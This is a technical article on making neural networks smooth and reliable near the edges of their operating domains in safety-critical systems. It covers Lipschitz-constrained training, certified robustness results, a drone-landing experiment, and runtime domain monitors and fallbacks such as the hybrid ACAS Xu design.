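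Suppose the best possible forecast for a set of days is 38 °C, and the actual temperatures vary around it with a standard deviation of 1 °C. On the days that turn out hotter than 40 °C, the forecast is too low by 2.4 °C on average. On those hotter than 41 °C, it is too low by 3.3 °C. The apparent error grows because a higher threshold selects days on which chance added more heat. To avoid this, testers should select cases by their inputs, which are known in advance. This effect cannot explain the heated-plate networks' errors, because the simulator's answers contain no randomness.

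Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes with the leading physics-based system, over land in 2022, counting both missed records and false alarms. The AI systems did better on heat and cold records at almost every forecast length and almost every margin by which the record was broken. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records became more extreme. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) checked forecasts against 5,778 weather stations and found that Google's WeatherNext 2 beat the physics-based system on records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead. Both studies count against the idea that AI forecasts fail whenever the weather goes beyond past records. But they only measure AI forecasts relative to the physics-based system, which may also get worse on records, so neither shows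 that AI forecasts are as accurate there as elsewhere.

Some worst cases occur far from any limit. One of the steering networks described earlier had its largest calculated bias at 41% of full fog. Mulle and colleagues also modelled a power grid with 20 variables, and the largest errors came in the first few seconds after a disturbance. About three quarters of the training samples showed the grid after it had settled. Adding two million samples from the early period halved the largest error in generator speed. This region was hard because the grid's behaviour changed quickly and the training data had too few examples of it.

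### When the claim holds

The largest error is likely to be at the edge if the training data stop there and the target is still curving. It is even more likely to be at a corner, where several parameters are poorly covered at once. If the target also bends more sharply near the limit, as lift does near the stall, the curvature and the lack of data beyond the limit both increase the error there. Most flight envelopes have at least one limit of this kind, so the worst error in a flight envelope is usually at its edge.

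The claim that the edge is hardest is much weaker if the training data extend a little past the limit, or if the target flattens out, as it did for the stiff robot arms. It is also weak for the median error, which may barely change across the domain. There is no general rule for slope, because a ReLU network's steepest region can be anywhere. Past the data, the network's slope soon stops changing, whatever the target does.

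An engineer can find the cause of an edge peak by retraining with data from slightly beyond the limit and testing on the original domain. If the peak disappears, the one-sided data caused it. If it remains, the target is probably difficult there, and the network needs more closely spaced examples or more capacity in that region. Widening the data by a few percent was enough in Mulle's experiment. If collecting data past the limit is unsafe, as with a stalled airliner, the data may have to come from a simulator, and the network will then learn the simulator's errors too.

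## Training networks to be smooth

Extra data near a limit can reduce a network's error there, but ordinary training does not restrict how steep the network becomes between examples. Engineers whose network exceeds its Lipschitz ceiling can penalise steepness during training and measure the result afterwards. They can also build the network from layers that cannot stretch distances, which fixes an upper bound on L before training starts. Penalties are easier to add to an existing project, but engineers have no guarantee until they verify the trained network.

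### Penalising unstable outputs

The simplest method adds random noise to each training input and leaves the correct output unchanged. For one input and small noise with variance σ², the average squared error at an example becomes about

(f(x) − y)² + σ² × slope².

The second term penalises steepness even where the target function is steep. If the correct control setting rises by 150 points per Mach and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 Mach, a network that matches the target exactly still gets a penalty of 2.25 at every example. Also, when there are many inputs, random noise rarely points in the direction that changes the output most.

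Ducoffe describes a more targeted method for the Airbus loads-to-stress networks. An attack finds a damaging perturbation of each training input. An extra loss term, the stability loss, then compares the network's output at the perturbed input with a label. If the label is the original stress, training penalises every change. The label can instead be the network's own output, clipped to the permitted band. An output inside the band then adds nothing to the stability loss, and training pulls an output outside the band back to the nearest limit. This suits a fixed tolerance better because the network can still follow the target within the band.

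About 40% of the 81 predicted stresses were problematic. For five of them, the Airbus researchers tried certified training, which replaces the attack with bound propagation. Bound propagation computes a range that contains every output over the box of permitted loads, and training penalises any part of that range outside the tolerance. With a separate network for each stress, attacks succeeded 5–10% less often than before, a modest gain for the extra computation.

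Adversarial training likewise uses the worst perturbations an attack can find, but a stronger attack may find more damaging ones. Brau and colleagues report that the best network trained this way for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, used 300 million generated images. It reached 74% accuracy under known attacks, with no guarantee against others.

Engineers can also penalise the gradient directly. Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022), in *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, note that gradient penalties don't guarantee a Lipschitz bound, while clipping every weight to a small range does but makes the network flatter than necessary. They build the LipSDP condition into training. A barrier term in the loss grows without limit as the network approaches a ceiling on its Lipschitz constant, so the optimiser stays below the ceiling if its steps are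 small enough. Their networks ended with constants just below the ceiling of 1.

This approach is hard to scale to large networks. In the related method of ul Abdeen and colleagues, the time for the semidefinite step grows with the cube of the number of neurons. Their faster version splits the condition into one per layer, but the best value for each layer is then its squared spectral norm, so the certificate is again the product of the layers' spectral norms, with the looseness that LipSDP was meant to avoid. The faster version also checks each condition only within a random set of directions, so an engineer should recompute the norms after training.

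### A layer that cannot stretch distances

If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the network, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Engineers who want a bound of 5 can multiply the output by 5.

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. It is simple, but it shrinks every direction by the same factor. If a matrix stretches one axis by a factor of 3 and leaves another unchanged, the normalised matrix leaves the first unchanged and shrinks the second to a third. After ten such layers, a difference along the weaker axis is 59,049 times smaller. Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss because they preserve every length.

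One way to build an orthogonal layer starts from any square matrix θ of trainable numbers. Let θᵀ be the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, and let A = θ − θᵀ, so that Aᵀ = −A. The layer multiplies its input by

Q = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …,

where I is the matrix that changes nothing. Exchanging rows and columns in every term replaces A with −A, so Qᵀ = exp(−A). The two exponentials cancel, which gives QᵀQ = I. For any two inputs x and y, and any bias b, the squared distance between Qx + b and Qy + b is therefore

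(x − y)ᵀQᵀQ(x − y) = (x − y)ᵀ(x − y),

the same as before the layer. If the activation functions also have a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Training can adjust θ freely by ordinary gradient descent, because every θ gives an orthogonal Q. For a two-by-two matrix, A contains a single number t, and Q is a rotation by t radians.

The Cayley transform uses a matrix inverse instead of an exponential, which takes less computing time, but Luo and colleagues note that it cannot produce every orthogonal matrix. Penalizing the difference between QᵀQ and I takes even less time, but it only brings the weights close to orthogonal.

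### Why ReLU wastes slope

Orthogonal weights preserve distances, but ReLU does not. For example, the function |x| has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. A ReLU network with a norm of 1 in each layer can map x to (x, −x)/√2, apply ReLU, add the two results and divide by √2. The output is only |x|/2, because one of the two neurons is off for any input and its share of the slope is lost. Ten such blocks in a row reduce the size of the slope to 1/1,024.

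Sorting avoids the loss because it only rearranges numbers, which preserves the length of the input vector. The MinMax activation sorts its inputs in pairs, putting the larger number first. It turns (x, −x)/√2 into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and subtracting the second number from the first and dividing by √2 gives exactly |x|. GroupSort sorts larger groups in the same way.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use a simpler activation function than MinMax, which takes the absolute value of three quarters of its inputs and leaves the rest unchanged. They prove that taking the absolute value of half the inputs, with an orthogonal matrix applied before and after, is equivalent to MinMax. The choice made little difference in their tests, where certified accuracy was 73.2% with three quarters, 72.9% with half and 72.7% with MinMax.

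ReLU can also work if the layer is residual, meaning that it adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, use the layer

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with τ between 0 and 2/‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. Suppose two inputs differ by d. Their difference is u = Wd before the ReLU and v after it, and each neuron satisfies v(u − v) ≥ 0, the same fact that LipSDP uses. The squared distance between the outputs is then at most

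‖d‖² − τ(2 − τ‖W‖²)‖v‖²,

which is never more than ‖d‖². With W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x) = −|x|, with no slope lost.

### Optimisers that keep the weights orthogonal

Constructions such as exp(A) add work to every training step. Hu and colleagues change the optimiser instead of building such a construction into the network. An ordinary gradient step would make an orthogonal matrix slightly non-orthogonal, so they remove the part of the gradient that would do this and multiply the matrix by the exponential of what remains. Because each step is small, a few terms of the exponential's power series are usually enough. The small errors add up, so once per pass through the data they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

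This works for ordinary matrices, but image networks usually rely on convolutions, which combine each pixel with its neighbours. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with shifts. It moves a quarter of its channels by one pixel, some in each direction, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its certified accuracy fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

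An optimiser can also enforce a looser limit. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) uses Muon, an optimiser whose update to each matrix has a spectral norm no larger than the learning rate η. Ordinary weight decay with coefficient λ multiplies the matrix by 1 − λη at each step. A matrix with norm w therefore has a norm of at most (1 − λη)w + η after the step, so a norm that starts below 1/λ can never exceed it. With λ = 0.1, no layer can stretch a distance more than tenfold. AdamW, a more common optimiser, gives no such guarantee because it does not cap the spectral norm of its updates.

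### Rewarding the margin

A classifier with L = 1 can still have useless certificates. If it labels every test image correctly but with a margin of only 0.001, its certified radius is the margin divided by √2, or about 0.0007. The loss therefore has to reward larger margins as well as correct labels.

A simple loss for a desired radius ε is the larger of zero and √2 × ε − margin. Researchers commonly use a radius of 36/255, or 0.141, for pixel values from 0 to 1. That requires a margin of 0.2, so an image with a margin of 0.15 adds 0.05 to the loss and one with 0.3 adds nothing. Most recent methods use a smoother version that subtracts an offset from the correct class's score during training, which pushes that score above the others by more than the offset.

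A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-56 classifier with a 1-Lipschitz one around the same photograph. The ordinary network's margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while the 1-Lipschitz network's prediction was certified not to change within a distance of 0.24.

Training for a large radius lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. AOL, a 2022 network trained with a loss that favours large radii, has a certified accuracy of 49.0% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255, compared with 43.3% for a LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters. But AOL's accuracy on unperturbed images is 71.6%, compared with 85.0% for LipNeXt.

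A network that predicts a number needs no margin loss, because the cap on L already limits how far its output can move.

### The best certified accuracies

LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracies of 2025–26 among 1-Lipschitz networks. These are its best results, with Euclidean radii:

| Images | Parameters | Accuracy, unperturbed | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
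|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 36/255 | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for 1 | 2 billion | 41.0% | – | – | 22.4% |

The two CIFAR networks also used generated images in training. Trained without these images, the 256-million version certifies 73.2% of CIFAR-10 at 36/255, compared with 70.6% for BRONet in 2025 and 61.4% for a Cayley network in 2021. The generated images raise its share to 79.2%, so the extra data helped more than the change in architecture since BRONet.

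Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt leads by 3 points on ImageNet at a radius of 36/255, but they compare it with a BRONet trained without generated images. When trained with them, BRONet reached 40.7%, half a point behind LipNeXt, and it has 86 million parameters compared with 2 billion for LipNeXt. LipNeXt's lead at a radius of 1 is more convincing, since the earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison certified only 14.2%.

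These radii are small. A distance of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image, changes each value by about two thirds of one step on the 0–255 scale. A radius of 1 allows about the same change per value in a 224 × 224 colour image. The certificates therefore cover very little of the noise that a real camera adds to every pixel.

The scores also assume that the computed constants are right. Brau and colleagues warn that LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic, so whether its constant is valid depends on rounding throughout the process. They also cite errors in the software for GloRo, an older method. The software certified 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share. An applicant would need a certifier that accounts for rounding errors, such as Murray's.

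### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for a classifier of any design. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If the top two labels have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 99% and 1%, the radius is 1.16. The formula works because the noise averages out abrupt changes, which makes Φ⁻¹ of each smoothed probability Lipschitz with constant 1/σ.

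Randomized smoothing estimates these probabilities by running the network thousands or tens of thousands of times for each certificate. Because they are estimates, a certificate can be wrong, usually with a permitted chance of 0.1%. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports producing certificates almost ten times faster by calculating how noise passes through a locally linear approximation of the network. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz networks are the two leading approaches for Euclidean perturbations, and researchers have begun to combine them.

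Smoothing is less useful for a controller. Suppose the output jumps from 0 to 100 points at some speed. Averaging it over Gaussian noise of 0.01 Mach produces a ramp that still climbs at about 40 points per 0.01 Mach. More noise would flatten the ramp but would also blur the parts of the target that the network should follow.

### Transformers with enforced bounds

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are harder to constrain because ordinary attention has no global Lipschitz constant. Newhouse and colleagues rescaled the attention scores, replaced each residual sum with a weighted average, removed the usual normalisation layers and limited the norm of every weight matrix during training.

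On Shakespeare's text, a small transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next token with 60% accuracy. Its loss was lower than a published baseline's, though the baseline may have been poorly tuned. Scaling up was much less successful. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. Matching the unconstrained model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text.

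A Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ has no practical value. The network's input vectors have a size of at most 1, so no two inputs are more than 2 apart, and the output changes far less than the bound allows. The true Lipschitz constant is probably far lower than the bound. In a sample of 393,000 pieces of text, the largest internal value was 160 in the constrained model, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained one. These smaller values help explain why the constrained models trained stably without normalisation layers.

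Furuya and colleagues design an attention layer that does not amplify a change to one piece of the input while the rest, its context, stays fixed. They prove that networks of these layers can approximate any function with the same property on a bounded domain. If the context changes, the Lipschitz constant is still finite but may grow with depth. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

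### Whether smoothness costs accuracy

As the example of the control setting showed earlier, a cap on L below the steepness of the target makes some error unavoidable. If the target rises by 1 over a width of 0.1 and engineers cap L at 5, the network can rise by only 0.5, so it is wrong by at least 0.25 at one end or the other. The general minimum is

(rise − L × width)/2.

At L = 10 it is zero. A cap that is too low does the most harm where the target is steepest, which in a flight envelope may be near the edge.

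Capping a network's Lipschitz constant need not reduce its accuracy if the cap is at least as high as the target function's constant. Brau and colleagues describe two proofs of this, one for networks with GroupSort and limited weights and one for 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU. Both kinds of network can approximate any Lipschitz function on a bounded domain as closely as desired without exceeding its constant. The proofs cover only networks with a single output, and neither shows that training will find the right weights.

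Capping a classifier's Lipschitz constant does not by itself reduce accuracy, because scaling down all the scores can meet the cap without changing any label. Requiring a certified radius can reduce accuracy. Two images of different classes that are 0.2 apart cannot both have correct labels certified to a radius of 36/255 (about 0.141), because some images would lie within both radii and need both labels. Photographs of different things are usually much further apart than that, so the low accuracy on ImageNet is mostly due to the limits of current networks and training. Training LipNeXt for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255 still lowered its ordinary accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%.

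Limiting a loose bound can also make a network too flat. The ten blocks described earlier return their input unchanged and have L = 1, but their layer product is 1,024. Scaling the weights to bring that product down to 1 would reduce the output's slope to about a thousandth of its correct value. Newhouse's large transformers probably have the same problem, since their training limits a calculated bound and not L itself. In a smaller experiment, Newhouse and colleagues trained two simple CIFAR-10 networks to the same 45% accuracy, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. A much lower bound therefore need not reduce accuracy, and the network with the lower bound also withstood attacks better.

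Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke gave a different reason for a cost in their 2021 paper *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n examples with d inputs each, and fits them more closely than the noise in their labels would allow a correct model to do. For a broad class of high-dimensional data and networks with weights of reasonable size, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about

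√(nd/p),

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. About n parameters can be enough to fit the examples, but a smooth fit needs about nd. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs each, that is 154 million parameters. For ImageNet it is about 190 billion, nearly a hundred times the size of the largest LipNeXt. These are rough figures, because photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels.

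The law is consistent with the approximation theorems, which establish that a smooth network exists but not how large it must be. It matters much less for a network with two inputs, such as speed and altitude, because the extra factor d is only 2. It also applies only to networks that fit the noise, so it does not require a larger network if engineers stop training before that point or have nearly exact data from a simulator.

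LipNeXt's results are consistent with the law. On 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times wider raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. But ordinary networks also improve with size, so the gain is weak evidence for Bubeck and Sellke's explanation.

### Landing a drone with four different caps

Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-ESO*, used a real drone to test the choice of cap on L. Close to the ground, air from the rotors pushes back on the drone and disturbs its landing. A conventional estimator, the extended state observer, infers this disturbance from the drone's motion. The researchers added a small network that predicts the disturbance, leaving the observer to correct the remaining error. They capped L by spectral normalisation and proved that the drone's errors stay bounded if the control gains are high enough for the chosen cap. A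 lower cap allows lower gains, because it limits how quickly the network's output can change with the drone's own movements.

They trained the network on landings over flat ground, then placed a slope near the landing zone to create new conditions. The table gives the average height error and its standard deviation in centimetres, with five landings in each of the main tests:

| Cap on L | Flat ground | Slope nearby |
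|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.73 ± 2.42 | 1.69 ± 2.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 ± 0.11 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 ± 0.12 | 1.53 ± 2.07 |
| 2.0 | 1.43 ± 2.11 | 2.59 ± 2.49 |
| Observer only, no network | 1.84 ± 1.89 | 0.66 ± 0.10 |

A cap of 1.0 was best in familiar conditions and 0.5 in new ones. At 0.2 the network was too flat to learn the disturbance, and at 2.0 it reacted too strongly to noise and unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues chose 1.0 for its accuracy over flat ground. A cap of 0.5 looks like the better choice, since it was 0.34 cm less accurate there but 0.90 cm more accurate near the slope.

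The ranking is uncertain because there were so few landings. Four errors of 0.6 cm and one of 5.2 cm would give almost exactly the result for a cap of 1.0 near the slope, so a single bad landing could account for the difference between that result and the one for a cap of 0.5. Chance also seems to have played a large part because the observer alone did better near the slope than over flat ground, although it had learned nothing about either. The caps cannot be applied directly to other systems, because the researchers scaled the inputs and outputs by their standard deviations before training.

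In a harder test, the drone flew fast figure-of-eights near the ground. With the network trained on landings and a cap of 1.0, the height error was 4.09 cm, more than twice the 1.91 cm with the observer alone. The cap limited how abruptly the network's predictions could change but did not ensure they were accurate. After the researchers retrained the network on 30 seconds of data from the new flights, the error fell to 0.89 cm.

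## Protecting the system at the edge of its domain

On flights unlike its training data, the drone's network did worse than no network at all, even with a cap on its Lipschitz constant. When engineers cannot show that a network is stable and accurate up to the edge of its operating domain, the rest of the system has to keep it away from the doubtful inputs or limit the effect of its errors. Most designs combine several of these measures:

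| Measure | What it receives | What it decides or does | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design margin | Training and test data | Extends the network's domain past the permitted one | No data exist beyond the limit |
| Input limit | Each sensor reading | Replaces a reading outside the range with the nearest allowed value | The network answers for conditions the aircraft is not in |
| Output limit | The network's output | Caps its value or its rate of change | A wrong output within the limits passes |
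| Domain monitor | Measured parameters | Decides whether the system may use the network | It ignores unlisted parameters and links between parameters |
| Unfamiliar-data monitor | The network's input or internal values | Decides whether they resemble the training data | The network is wrong on familiar-looking data |
| Fallback | Sensor readings | Supplies the output when a monitor rejects the network | Its output differs sharply from the network's |

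### Margins and limits

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that a network domain larger than the system's can improve both performance and stability, as training on a wider range did in HiPreNets. The margin between the two domains must cover both sensor noise and system delays. Suppose the network may operate up to Mach 0.40, the speed reading can be wrong by 0.01 either way, and the aircraft can gain another 0.01 before the fallback takes over. While the network is still in control, the aircraft can then reach Mach 0.42 and the reading can reach 0.43.

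Capping the input is simpler, and it cannot make the system steeper because it never moves two readings further apart. But the output stops responding to the input past the cap. If the correct control setting rises by 150 points per unit of Mach number, a network whose input is capped at Mach 0.40 gives a setting 3 points too low at Mach 0.42.

Capping each parameter separately does not enforce a sloping side of the domain. Software can instead move a reading that falls outside the domain to the nearest permitted point. This never increases the Euclidean distance between two readings if the domain is convex, but it can if the domain has a notch, because two almost identical readings in the middle of the notch may move to opposite sides.

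An output cap limits the size of an error but not the steepness of the network between the caps. It can sometimes catch errors that checks on the input miss. Kaakai and colleagues point out that an input monitor may be unable to detect novelties, which are inputs that look normal because the domain lacks a parameter, but that the resulting output sometimes falls outside its normal range. A limit on the output's rate of change spreads a jump over time. At 2 points per step, a false jump of 60 points takes 30 steps, but so does a correct one, and in a feedback loop the delay can cause oscillation.

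### What a domain monitor cannot see

The simplest domain monitor compares each parameter with its allowed range. Together, the ranges form a box that can include impossible combinations of values. For example, Werner and colleagues defined a domain for PYCASX, an experimental collision-avoidance system, that allows aeroplanes any altitude from 10,000 to 66,000 ft and any airspeed from 0 to 600 knots. This domain includes an aeroplane at 66,000 ft with zero airspeed. They acknowledge that their table format cannot express limits that link parameters. Once someone has identified such limits, a monitor can enforce them as inequalities.

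A monitor also checks only the parameters included in the domain. Werner and colleagues criticise the ACAS Xu domain from EASA's MLEAP project because it has only six parameters, compared with 16 in their own domain for horizontal avoidance. The six do not include the type of aircraft, so a monitor would accept a helicopter at an ordinary speed and distance. A longer list helps only if its entries are realistic, though. The domain from Werner and colleagues specifies no GPS error and a pilot reaction time of zero, so read strictly, it excludes every real flight.

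Leaving the domain also differs from encountering unfamiliar data inside it. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but has few examples in the training data. The detector may also have failed to learn a sign because of how engineers trained it. A monitor that measures how far an input is from the training data has a good chance of flagging both the Chinese sign and the rare European one. That distance gives no basis for flagging a sign that appears often in the data but that the network never learned.

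Hodge and colleagues also list causes of unfamiliar data, including a worn camera mounting and software that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. Suppose a network accepts temperatures from −40 to 50 °C. A range check catches the mistake when a 20 °C day arrives as 68, but misses it when a 5 °C day arrives as 41, because 41 is within the range. Kaakai and colleagues suggest cross-checking such inputs against an independent source.

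### Drawing the boundary from data

When nobody can write down the links between parameters, recorded data may show them. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, place a bell-shaped bump, or kernel, on each recorded point. Bump i has a height aᵢ(x) that is 1 at its own point and falls towards 0 with distance. The bumps combine into a score between 0 and 1:

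α(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) × (1 − a₂(x)) × … × (1 − a_N(x)).

For example, two bumps that each have a height of 0.5 at x give a score of 0.75. An input is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The bumps are widest where recorded points lie close together and much narrower around isolated points, so one stray recording cannot add a large region to the domain.

Engineers set the threshold by choosing a maximum false-alarm rate and scoring held-out recordings. With 999 recordings and a maximum rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score, and a new input from the same conditions has at most a 1% chance of scoring below it. If engineers also have examples of conditions outside the domain, the method finds the highest-scoring one, narrows the bump that contributes most to its score, and repeats until all these examples score below a chosen limit.

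On artificial domains with known boundaries, the false-alarm rates were 0.6–1.1% for a budget of 1%, 4.9–5.2% for 5% and 9.9–10.4% for 10%. The monitor rejected 93.6–99.8% of the points outside the domain. Calibrating the threshold matters, because with a fixed threshold of 0.5 the method accepted 86% of the outside points in a five-parameter test.

For a more realistic test, Christensen and colleagues used recorded states from a vertical collision-avoidance system and cut a hole in the domain. The hole contained every state with an altitude difference of at most 300 ft and at most 8 seconds to the closest approach. A real system would have to work in exactly those conditions, so this tests only whether the method can find a hole. The table shows how often each monitor missed an exit into it:

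| Monitor | Points in the hole accepted as inside |
|---|---|
| Convex hull of the recorded points | 54.7% |
| Kernels | 4.2% |
| Kernels, with examples from the hole | 0.55% |

The convex hull does badly because it fills in gaps between recorded points. The 0.55% is a best case, because the method had 62,192 examples from the hole, and few projects will have that many recordings of conditions they want to avoid.

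False alarms were a bigger problem. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, the monitor rejected 41% of the test points inside the known domain of the vertical system and 54% of those inside the domain of the horizontal system. Half of the test points were spread evenly over a slightly enlarged domain, large parts of which the recorded states did not cover. The limit therefore holds only for flights like those already recorded. If an applicant has promised that the network will work throughout the domain, the fallback would still replace it in much of that domain.

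The method was also slightly less accurate than an ordinary density estimate at separating inside from outside on all the two-dimensional test domains. For certification, the method has the advantages that the same data always give the same boundary, whatever their order, and that it needs no second neural network.

The monitor can use a lot of memory. Storing 622,110 points with five parameters each takes about 12 MB at four bytes per number, four times as much as the ACAS Xu networks. However, 5,000 randomly chosen points matched the known domain almost exactly as well as the full set. A more basic limitation, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the boundary shows where data are dense and not where the system is safe, so the monitor accepts unsafe conditions if the recordings include them.

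### False alarms, missed exits and flicker

Lowering a monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed exits from the domain. Even a 1% false-alarm rate means an average of 36 false alarms an hour if the monitor checks once a second.

Noise near the boundary makes a monitor switch back and forth. In the takeoff example, the component has to work without its network below sea level. Amsterdam's main airport is about 11 ft below sea level. If altitude errors are spread evenly over ±50 ft, 39% of the readings there will be above zero, and the system will keep alternating between the network and the fallback during the takeoff roll.

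The usual way to stop the flicker is hysteresis, which uses a different threshold in each direction. Suppose the system switches to the fallback when the reading drops below 50 ft and returns to the network only when it rises above 150 ft. At a constant altitude, the readings span at most 100 ft, so they cannot cross both thresholds. A reading of at least 50 ft also guarantees that the aircraft is not below sea level, so the system never misses an exit from the domain. However, hysteresis causes more false alarms. At an airport 80 ft above sea level, the system will soon switch to the fallback and stay there until the aircraft climbs, although the network could have handled the takeoff.

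If the noise has no fixed limit, hysteresis makes flicker rarer but does not eliminate it. With Gaussian noise, a gap of four standard deviations and one independent reading per second, an aircraft midway between the thresholds switches about every 44 seconds. With a gap of six standard deviations, it switches about every 12 minutes. Requiring several readings in a row to cross the threshold also reduces flicker, but it delays the response to a real exit and so requires a larger design margin.

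Hysteresis also complicates the stability requirement. Between 50 and 150 ft, the same reading can produce the network's output or the fallback's, depending on earlier readings. The system's output is no longer a function of its current input alone, so a stability test has to cover both modes and the switch between them.

### The slope that a handover adds

A fallback can be a lookup table, a conventional controller or a simple action such as returning control to the pilot. It offers little protection if it depends on the same faulty sensor as the network. Switching to it can also make the output discontinuous, even if the network and the fallback are both smooth. If their outputs differ by 10 points where the system switches, an arbitrarily small change in the input can move the output by 10 points, so the combined system has no Lipschitz constant.

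Engineers can avoid the jump by blending the two outputs. Let f be the network, g the fallback, and w a weight that falls from 1 to 0 across a band of inputs. The output is

h = wf + (1 − w)g,

and the product rule gives its gradient:

∇h = w∇f + (1 − w)∇g + (f − g)∇w.

The first two terms are a weighted average of the two gradients, so their sum is never steeper than the steeper of f and g. The last term is the slope that the blend adds. If the outputs differ by 10 points and w falls evenly from 1 to 0 across a band 0.05 Mach wide, the slope of w has a magnitude of 20 per Mach, and the blend adds 10 × 20 = 200 points per Mach. Sensor noise of 0.01 Mach then moves the output by 2 points, twice the tolerance in the earlier example, even if f and g are flat.

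An S-shaped weight removes the kinks at the ends of the band but makes the middle steeper. The common curve 3t² − 2t³ raises the added slope from 200 to 300. A wider band reduces the added slope, but may need more room than the domain has. If f and g can each have a slope of 60 points per Mach in the same direction as the added slope, and the limit is 100, the blend may add only 40. A linear weight then needs a band at least 10/40 = 0.25 Mach wide, which is more than half of the takeoff domain.

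Reducing the difference between f and g is usually better. Engineers can train the network on the fallback's outputs inside the band, though the network will then copy the fallback's errors there. If the difference drops to half a point, the same 0.05 band adds a slope of only 10. The band also has to lie where both f and g are reliable, which is another reason to have a design margin.

A system can also shift gradually from the network's output to the fallback's over time. Spreading a 10-point difference over five seconds changes the output by 2 points per second, however quickly the input crosses the boundary. But any blend fails when the average of two good outputs is a bad one. If the network steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, averaging them sends the vehicle straight at it.

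### The hybrid ACAS Xu design

ACAS Xu has the same problem, since flying straight is halfway between "strong left" and "strong right". *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) uses a hard switch, but lets the network act only where it agrees with the original lookup tables. A fallback is useful here because Bak and Tran later found an early network-only version unsafe.

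The grid of the tables divides the inputs into boxes. For each box, Damour and colleagues listed the advisories that the tables give at its corners and used verifiers to find every advisory the network could give anywhere inside. If all of the network's advisories were on the tables' list, they assigned the box to the network. Otherwise, they assigned it to a safety net, an extract from the original tables. In flight, a check module finds the current box and selects the network or the safety net, whichever was assigned to it.

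The full input space has about 37 billion boxes. To make the proofs manageable, Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds of both aircraft and considered only encounters in which the aircraft had already lost their vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly, a fast bound-propagation tool, took about 15 minutes to process them. The slower solvers Reluplex and Planet took 48 to 63 hours on the boxes DeepPoly could not settle.

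The list of failed boxes took up 974 kB with the original network design. At 24 bytes per box, that is about 40,600 boxes, or 13% of the total. With the designers' own networks, the list took up about 4 kB, or roughly 170 boxes. The designers had trained these networks on every table entry and encouraged overfitting, which makes sense when the tables contain all the correct answers. The 24 bytes store only a box's limits, so its table entries need extra memory.

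The hard regions again depended on the target function. When the other aircraft is within 5,000 ft, the tables' cost for "clear of conflict" rises quickly from 0 to 15,000, and Damour and colleagues note that networks have difficulty with a function that is much steeper in some places than in others. The networks' agreement with the tables fell as the distance approached its lower limit. At very short range the advisories have nearly equal costs, so a small error can change which one is chosen.

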